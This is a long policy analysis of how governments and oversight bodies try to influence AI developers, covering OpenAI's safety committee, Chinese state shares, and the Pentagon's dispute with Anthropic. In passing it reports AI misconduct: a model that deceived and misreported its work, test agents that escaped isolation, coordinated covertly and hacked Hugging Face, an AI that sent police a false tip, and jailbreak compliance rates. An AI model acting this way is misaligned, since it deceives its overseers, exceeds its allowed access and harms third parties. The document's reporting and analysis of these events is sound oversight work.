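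This is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. It partly counters the claim by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. But the models, the dates and the reasons for the two delays are not public. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

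OpenAI also publicly held back several models in 2026, and the committee's part in those decisions is unknown. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, the company said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections, and that the model was now safe enough to release.

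OpenAI cancelled the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had not quite met the bar for staying within its authorised task or for describing its work to users.

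OpenAI's two posts and Jain's published comments do not mention the committee. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) describes the cancellation as a seemingly unilateral decision by the company and argues that a government should make such decisions. The committee may have pushed for the cancellation in private, or the safety staff may have expected the committee to object and acted first. The public record is equally consistent with managers deciding on their own. Christiano had been on the committee for less than three weeks, and nothing connects him with the outcome.

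The hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a harder case for the committee. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, the AI agents had been exchanging messages through an improvised channel since May. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack.

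A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The approval right might have prevented it, but only if someone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and it is not public whether anyone did. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Christiano can read an evaluation and see what is missing from it, which many directors can't, but he still depends on employees to show him the right one.

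### What two attorneys general obtained

State governments helped secure the committee's authority. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to benefit all of humanity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, it needed Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, not to object. Both agreed conditionally in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries.

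| | California Attorney General | Delaware Department of Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety authority | The committee stays in the nonprofit, can halt releases and has an approval right by contract. On safety and security, company directors may consider only the mission. | The same power to halt releases and the same duty for company directors |
| Notice | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint company directors or a headquarters outside California. Advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance |
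| Access | Meetings with nonprofit directors twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter. A copy of the committee's contract. | No regular meetings among the published conditions |
| Enforcement | The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes. Neither side can end the agreement alone. | The published conditions name no court |

Both states also required that the committee's chair not sit on the company's board but have the right to attend all board meetings and receive the same safety information as the directors. California can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review the changes that require 21 days' notice.

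OpenAI directors' duty to consider only the mission is stricter than anything in S. 4825, which has five unranked goals. They may not weigh a drop in the share price against a safety risk. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A director could still argue that the mission favours releasing a model early, for example if it helps defenders find security flaws.

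The attorneys general get notice of changes to the corporate structure, but not of decisions about models. The published conditions don't oblige OpenAI to warn them of a bad test result or an upcoming release, or to report that the committee has overruled the managers. They might hear of these at the quarterly meetings, since OpenAI must give California timely information about its operations. Neither official can stop a release. They would have good grounds to sue if OpenAI tried to abolish the committee's veto, but a lawsuit would be much harder if the committee simply never used it.

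Jennings has suggested she would go to court if necessary. Not For Private Gain quoted her in an earlier update as saying "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

The conditions may also have helped to create Christiano's seat. They required OpenAI to have, within a year of the restructuring, a nonprofit director besides Kolter who did not sit on the company's board. Ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI still had no such director. Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. As an observer, he is not a member of the company's board, so he appears to meet Delaware's version of the condition. He may not meet California's version, which requires a "current" director. Read strictly, that means someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, before Christiano joined.

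### Early access without a veto

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, also encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped that request after the industry complained of overregulation. The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to qualify, using a classified testing process that the Commerce Department helps develop.

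The order bars federal agencies from requiring a licence or advance approval for an AI product. Early access is therefore roughly the opposite of a golden share, because it may teach officials a lot without giving them the power to block anything. If officials discovered on the third day of testing that a model helps people attack power grids, they would have 27 days under the order to persuade the company to hold it back. If they failed, they would need some other legal power to stop the release.

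Nor would access 30 days before release have helped with the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

Persuasion by the federal government can be forceful, though, as Intel's directors found in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the left-leaning Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework that governs the reviews. They argued that early access gives the government the power to withhold a model from the public or restrict its use. The order's ban on advance approval suggests otherwise, but outsiders can't check how officials use their access while the framework is confidential. The groups also warned that a process known only to the largest developers could favour them over smaller ones.

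### The White House accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the White House published deadlines on December 3, after a meeting with the companies. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

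The government has set the timetable but lets the companies choose the committee members and auditors. None of the published commitments puts an official on the board committee or gives one a say in choosing the auditor. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. The last commitment, to have an independent safety committee, may change little at OpenAI, which already has the Safety and Security Committee. A company without such a committee would have to create one, and that could matter more than the audit because a standing committee can ask questions all year.

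The administration has not explained how it will check compliance, but it treats some obligations as mandatory. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House task force on AI responded that it was "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). It is unclear whether any law supports that demand.

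Dario Amodei wants Congress to go further. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would place evaluators inside frontier labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. METR's team already has employee-like access at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and a company could not withdraw access because it disliked the findings.

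His plan would also let evaluators see a problem during training and let the government act on it before release, two powers that the other arrangements keep separate. In this respect the evaluators would be close to resident inspectors. Their independence would depend heavily on who employed them and who received their reports. CAISI is an obvious candidate for both roles, but it is in a weak position.

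### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement, so its exact form remains uncertain.

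Other signs of CAISI's weakness are easier to confirm. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. One director lost the job within days of starting in April. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

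Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. A test showing that a model is good at helping people make biological weapons would embarrass its developer, and perhaps also an administration that had recently praised the developer. If CAISI published its results, other researchers could at least notice a strange omission, but without publications they could not tell whether a reassuring finding had been softened.

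Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a serious argument, because an agency with $10 million and no permanent director can easily be right about a model and be ignored, whereas a call from the White House would get a chief executive's attention. The centre was also never very independent in law, since it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. It did have some distance from daily politics and a habit of publishing. It could have kept publishing while gaining prominence, so the lack of publications is more worrying than the reporting line.

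### Can an official inside a lab be more independent than the agency?

An official sent into a lab by CAISSI would probably be no more independent than CAISSI itself. The official's manager could soften a report, reassign the official or leave the post empty, and the White House could pressure the manager. Good access would not help much if the findings went no further than a manager in Washington. A law could change this by giving the official a fixed term, protection from dismissal and a right to publish, or at least to inform Congress. No current federal arrangement is known to give an official inside a lab these protections.

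Christiano is more independent of the White House than CAISI is, because his OpenAI seat does not depend on the government. If the administration wanted OpenAI to release a model quickly for use against foreign hackers and he thought it unsafe, he could vote to stop the release and keep his seat, even if he lost his federal post.

If the pressure came from OpenAI instead, Christiano's position would be weaker. The company's staff control most of what he sees, and the Foundation's board could decide it no longer wanted him. Because of the recusal, he could not ask CAISSI to test the model again under his direction. Kolter's refusal to discuss the committee's decisions suggests that Christiano could not easily make a dispute public either. He could resign, and people would notice because of his reputation, but he could do that only once and might not be free to explain why.

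## State shareholders and Party committees in Chinese AI developers

China is the only country where the state already has a place inside a large group of advanced AI developers. The national internet regulator holds tiny stakes, with board seats, in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. Public funds have bought shares in start-ups such as Zhipu and DeepSeek, and many technology companies have an internal Chinese Communist Party committee. The state tightly controls what these companies' chatbots say about politics, but there is little sign that its presence makes the companies more careful about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

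### One per cent of ByteDance's Beijing company

ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. In late April 2021 it sold 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, to a state-owned firm. Wu Shugang, a government official, joined the subsidiary's board as part of the deal, the South China Morning Post reported. The money came from three state entities, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator and censor, where Wu worked.

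According to Business Insider India, the state paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000 at the time) for its share in the ByteDance subsidiary, and the deal included the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. That price would value the whole subsidiary at roughly $30 million. Bloomberg News' *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat* (2021) calls ByteDance the world's largest private technology company, so the price was token and the state was not buying the share for its dividends.

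ByteDance's subsidiary matters because it holds licences that Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and the news app Toutiao need to operate legally. Chinese law keeps foreign owners out of many online media businesses, so companies with foreign investors usually put their licences in a separate Chinese-owned company and tie it to the offshore parent by contract. ByteDance later renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service, partly to stop people confusing it with the parent, as The Information reported.

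Chinese officials call such a stake a special management share, while the press usually calls it a golden share. The Party leadership proposed the idea in 2013 for state media groups that were becoming commercial companies. According to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald, China's media regulator advised state investors in 2016 to demand a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

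The Financial Times also reported that Wu's seat gives him a say in the subsidiary's strategy, investments and mergers, a vote on its three top executives and their pay, and the power to choose the person in charge of censoring content. Unlike an ordinary golden share, this stake comes with a board seat, so Wu sees what the rest of the board sees. But his special powers are about content, and none of the reported powers explicitly covers tests for dangerous abilities or the release of AI models, though a say in strategy could perhaps extend to them.

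Wu's position resembles that of a resident inspector with a vote, because he came from the regulator whose rules ByteDance has to follow. A stake worth 2 million yuan gives the CAC no financial reason to be lenient with the company, so the conflict between its roles as owner and regulator is weak. But Wu and the officials who regulate ByteDance have the same boss, so the CAC would have a reason not to expose him if he missed or ignored a problem.

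The purchase may have had little to do with the company's products. Sayari (2026), a corporate-data firm, cites media reports that the stake was a response to the Trump administration's attempt to make ByteDance sell TikTok's US business. In 2023, when a US lawmaker asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, about a golden share, he replied that the Communist Party had no voting rights in ByteDance, the parent company, but did not address the subsidiary.

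### Alibaba, Tencent and Weibo

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has similar state shareholders in two media units. In September 2022, an investment vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of a unit of Youku, Alibaba's video service. Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* reports that the group put Jin Jun, general manager of one of its subsidiaries, on the board. On January 4, 2023, a CAC investment fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a CAC official, became a director that day. The fund's other backers include the state companies CITIC, China Post and China Mobile, according to The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent*.

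People familiar with the Guangzhou deal told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control of content on Youku and on UCWeb, a web browser. According to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the entertainment arm brings in about 4% of Alibaba's revenue. A different part of the group develops the Qwen models, and no public report describes a special management share there.

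At that time the government was also negotiating a stake in one of Tencent's main Chinese operating companies. Weibo, a Twitter-like social network, had already sold 1% of a subsidiary. The buyer can appoint one of three directors and veto certain matters, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Securing Shares and Appointing Directors"... China Directly Intervenes in Internet Companies' Management*.

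All of these directors sit on the boards of companies that handle videos, news and posts. An Alibaba engineer who found that a new Qwen model could plan a cyberattack would have no obvious reason to tell the board of a video subsidiary. If the CAC wanted its directors to influence decisions about model safety, it would first have to move them to the units that make those decisions.

### What a Party committee does

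A Party committee in a private company is an organisation of the employees who belong to the Communist Party. It usually runs study sessions, recruits members and explains Party policy to staff. It answers to a higher Party body, often the one for the local district, rather than to shareholders.

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full Party members. The Company Law in force since July 2024 obliges companies to provide the necessary conditions for that organisation's activities. In state-funded companies, the law also gives the Party organisation a role in discussing major business decisions. It does not give a private company's Party committee a board vote or a veto.

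A company can give its Party committee more power by amending its charter. In 2015 the Party began a campaign to write itself into the charters of state-owned companies and circulated a template of ten provisions. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, a summary from the European Corporate Governance Institute, explains that some were purely symbolic, such as a mention of the Party's constitution. The stronger ones require the board to consult the committee before making major decisions.

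Lin and Milhaupt's *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021) examines which listed companies adopted these provisions between 2015 and 2018. The policy was mandatory for state-owned companies and did not apply to private ones, yet about 10% of listed state-owned companies did not adopt the provisions and nearly 6% of private companies did. According to *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a summary of the research by Stanford University's SCCEI, private adopters tended to have politically connected directors or chief executives. That suggests many of them were showing loyalty rather than responding to an order.

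Charter provisions for Party committees have since become much more common, but mostly in their weaker form. An update from ECGI shows that by the end of 2022 nearly 37% of listed private companies had written a Party committee into their charters, while fewer than 5% had adopted provisions that gave it real power. So an AI developer's Party committee probably has little formal authority over a model release, unless the company's charter includes those stronger provisions.

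Still, a study of all 3,537 companies listed on the mainland's main share market, which its author described for Oxford Law Blogs (2021), found that some outside shareholders and some managers of state-owned companies resisted the provisions. They presumably would not have done so if the changes never had any effect.

A Party committee can also have influence that no charter mentions. ByteDance's Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also a vice-president and its editor-in-chief. A secretary with a senior management job already attends the meetings where managers make decisions. But this overlap makes the committee less useful to an employee with a safety concern, who would be reporting it to a senior manager.

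### State money in the start-ups

Public venture funds, another kind of state shareholder, invest large sums in start-ups. The Congressional Research Service cites a study which found that, among Chinese AI firms that had raised both government and private venture capital, 71% had received the government money first. In those firms, the state could settle its terms, including any rights over company decisions, before private investors arrived.

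Zhipu (also called Z.ai) is the clearest example among the leading model developers. Within a few weeks in March 2025, it raised money from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Cities usually want such investments to bring jobs and help local businesses. Zhipu therefore has several local governments to satisfy, each with its own economy to promote and no obvious reason to ask for slower releases.

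Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June the market valued it at $95 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). At that price, 1% of the company is worth $950 million, so the owner-regulator conflict could be much stronger than at ByteDance's subsidiary. It helps that the CAC, not the cities that invested, makes the final decision on whether a chatbot may open to the public.

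Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, grew mainly on private funding. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company. The CAC owns 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary, but that stake gives the CAC no vote at Moonshot. A Shanghai state investment company had invested in StepFun, a Shanghai developer, by the end of 2024.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan in its first round, which observers had expected a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, to lead. One of Jiang's sources said his investment would let him keep steering the company towards artificial general intelligence. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second round in October. Joining the round does not by itself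 mean that they received voting rights or a board seat.

The state had influence over DeepSeek long before it owned shares in the company. According to news reports from March 2025, DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, and provincial officials were screening investors before they could meet its managers. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, because they might reveal confidential information.

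Such controls could improve safety by protecting models from theft. They also make it harder for Chinese safety researchers to discuss problems, such as a model that deceives its testers, with foreign colleagues. Employees who cannot leave the country have fewer options after a dispute with management.

### Political answers and catastrophic risks

Chinese regulators have checked chatbots before launch since August 2023. Companies must carry out a security assessment and file it with the authorities before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires them to prepare at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

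The standard lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and later groups cover discrimination, business misconduct and violations of personal rights. There is no separate category for helping to make a biological weapon or for a model escaping its developer's control. Chinese officials know about these dangers. A government-backed safety framework discussed both in September 2025, but it is not binding.

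The filing rules also exempt research and internal use, so a company can run a powerful new model on its own computers for months before any filing is due. OpenAI's models were at this internal stage when they broke into Hugging Face. A well-informed state director could add the most to the filing system during this period, but no public account shows one doing so.

DeepSeek illustrates how a model can be politically controlled but poorly protected against other misuse. In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Party narratives about four times as often. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and DeepSeek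 has released newer models since. At the time of the tests, DeepSeek had no outside shareholders, so the state was getting politically acceptable answers without a seat.

### Has a state shareholder ever delayed a model?

No state shareholder in a Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release for safety reasons. It may have happened privately, since neither the companies nor the funds publish board minutes.

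The best-known delay linked to the state was a side effect of industrial policy. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Officials had encouraged the company to use those chips instead of Nvidia's because they wanted a stronger domestic chip industry.

The Chinese state has also stopped products many times without owning shares in the companies behind them. In 2018, three years before Wu joined the board, regulators closed Neihan Duanzi, a popular ByteDance joke app, over vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, and the company planned to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. During the crackdown that began in 2020, the government blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers.

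The US government did something similar to AI models in 2026, also without owning shares. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after its June release, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. A state evidently has quicker ways to hold back a model than a vote on a company's board.

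### How the companies score on safety

The most recent independent ratings are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. It collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents, benchmark results and a company survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded each domain against absolute standards. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

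| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | D- | D | F |
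| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies score well below the three leaders, but the grades for each domain are more informative than the totals. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got their best grades on current harms, which includes harmful answers, watermarks and privacy, and they beat Meta there. They failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before release, while Meta did not. This is roughly the pattern that would result if the state inspected chatbots' answers more closely than their dangerous abilities.

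None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Zhipu had promised to publish one by February 2025 when it signed a set of international commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a Chinese model for such a document in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. This framework for frontier risks covers biological misuse and loss of control. State investors could have asked the companies they own to adopt it or write their own, but if they did, the companies had not complied by June 2026.

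Published test results are also scarce. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that SemiAnalysis could match a safety result to 31 of them, and only nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. Companies may have run tests privately, and a total that large surely includes many minor versions. The count also covers only Chinese companies, so it doesn't show how often Western developers publish results for similar models.

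### Why the scores cannot isolate the effect of a seat

The Chinese state invests in Z.ai, but it also censors the company, licenses its services and decides what it may disclose. All Chinese developers face those rules, with or without a state shareholder, so the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai should not be read as the effect of state ownership. The index attributes the ratings of all three largely to "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

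Some of the gap also arises because the index rewards openness, so a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing will score badly. Two of its indicators are whether a company took part in the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Z.ai returned the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A Chinese company might hesitate to give an American campaign group details of its internal security, whoever its shareholders are.

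State ownership is not consistently associated with higher or lower scores outside China either. xAI had no US government shareholder and scored lower than Z.ai. Mistral, whose shareholders include the French public investment bank Bpifrance, scored lowest.

Comparing Chinese companies removes some of these problems because they share a regulator. DeepSeek had not yet closed its first outside funding round on June 3, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. It scored 0.47, compared with 0.88 for Z.ai, which had several state investors. This is weak evidence in favour of state shareholders, because it rests on two companies, one of which did not answer the survey. Alibaba Cloud scored almost the same as Z.ai, although the state's known special shares at Alibaba are in its media units.

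The scores also show no clear trend. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, Zhipu scored 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. Both companies, one with state investors and one without, rose to a D in the December 2025 edition. A year after the July edition, both scored lower than in December but still higher than in July 2025.

### Discipline or conformity?

Supporters of state presence argue that regulators cannot supervise such companies from outside. Ivan Platonov, a technology analyst in Beijing, said in KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* that the companies are "a black box, in many aspects" to the Chinese state. He thought that, by the regulators' logic, Douyin and Toutiao needed supervision from inside because of the amount of data they handle. The argument has some force for AI, because a director or a Party secretary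 might hear about a failed test that the company left out of a filing.

China's content rules also show that its companies can quickly meet a demanding standard when the state insists on one. If Beijing required a biological weapons test for every new model, developers would probably start testing within months. But the state could do this by adding a category to the filing rules, which would cover every developer that offers a public service, not just those with a state director. A state director would help mainly with enforcement, and only if they understood the tests. The officials and media managers in the known seats seem to have been chosen for other skills.

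Critics reply that officials inside a company mostly produce political conformity. The charter studies fit this view fairly well, since most of the private companies that wrote a Party committee into their charters gave it no real power. The reported rights at ByteDance also fit, since they are most specific about content. Political ties may not improve physical safety either, since the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found higher rates of worker deaths at politically connected firms in other Chinese industries.

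Deferring to the government may also weaken a company's own judgement. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Chinese developers for relying entirely on government guidance about highly advanced AI, a strategy they called "complete passivity". A manager who expects the state to say when a model is too dangerous has less reason to build a team that could find out. An official on the board could make this worse if the company and the official each assume that the other is checking. But the deference probably comes more from regulation than from share ownership, because the reviewers made the same criticism of DeepSeek before it had any outside shareholders.

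I find the critics' view more convincing on the present evidence, at least for catastrophic risk. State presence coincides with strict control of what the state measures, but with no visible improvement in what it doesn't. This doesn't show that the seats do harm. They may make little difference in a country where the government can close an app by order.

DeepSeek could soon provide a better test of whether state shareholders affect safety decisions. It scored 0.47 on the Future of Life Institute's index before it had outside investors, and since October it has had powerful state-backed ones. The index is published twice a year, so later editions should show whether DeepSeek starts testing for dangerous abilities or publishes a safety framework. The cause of any change would still be uncertain, because the October round raised nearly $16 billion, and DeepSeek could use some of it to hire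 a safety team even if its new shareholders didn't ask for one.

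## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. The government had no seat at the company, so it relied on contract terms, public threats and procurement law. Three months later a different department ordered Anthropic to withhold its newest models, which the department considered too risky.

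### A contract with two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in August 2026 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California after Anthropic sued. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike on its own.

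Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, or change or switch off a model that was already running on military systems. If an officer had ignored either limit, the company would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace every restriction with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

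### Who should decide what the military may do?

The department bases its case on democracy. Congress decides what is lawful, voters choose the president, and officers answer to the president for how they fight, but nobody elected Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military an essential tool while keeping control over some of its lawful uses.

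The limits also raised a practical worry about whether the military could count on Claude during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander facing a swarm of drones can't wait for that call to be answered. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but an officer might still have wondered whether it would object to a later one.

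Anthropic's case was about reliability and rights. Amodei told Michael that, judging by its training and testing, Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that legislators had not anticipated how much AI could learn about Americans from surveillance, so a lawful programme could go much further than they had intended. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

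One of the two limits rests on a claim that the product isn't ready for a particular job. A manufacturer is well placed to make that claim, much as an aircraft maker sets a maximum speed, and the department could have tested it. The surveillance limit is more of a political judgement, because Anthropic was refusing to help with something that Congress might have allowed, so the department's democratic argument is stronger there. For both limits, though, that argument mainly supports buying from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the department's right to do so.

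### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the district court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services it considers essential.

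The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

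The formal paperwork came later. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter the same day.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it.

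### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the business, so his description is not neutral evidence of what OpenAI conceded.

In May, the department reached agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The announcement does not identify the companies or describe the terms. If officials followed Hegseth's January instruction, all eight contracts contain the clause that Anthropic rejected. A company could still have negotiated technical safeguards alongside that clause.

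The same directive requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on. It also calls for models from several suppliers, which would make any one supplier easier to replace.

By September 10, the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to finish the move within weeks. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of uses the company thought unsafe, but it may have done little to stop the department from using other companies' AI for them.

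### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9.

In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could use backdoors to disable Claude during an operation. The government later retreated from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining justification was a lack of trust in Anthropic, which the memo attributed largely to the company's statements in the press. Lin stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

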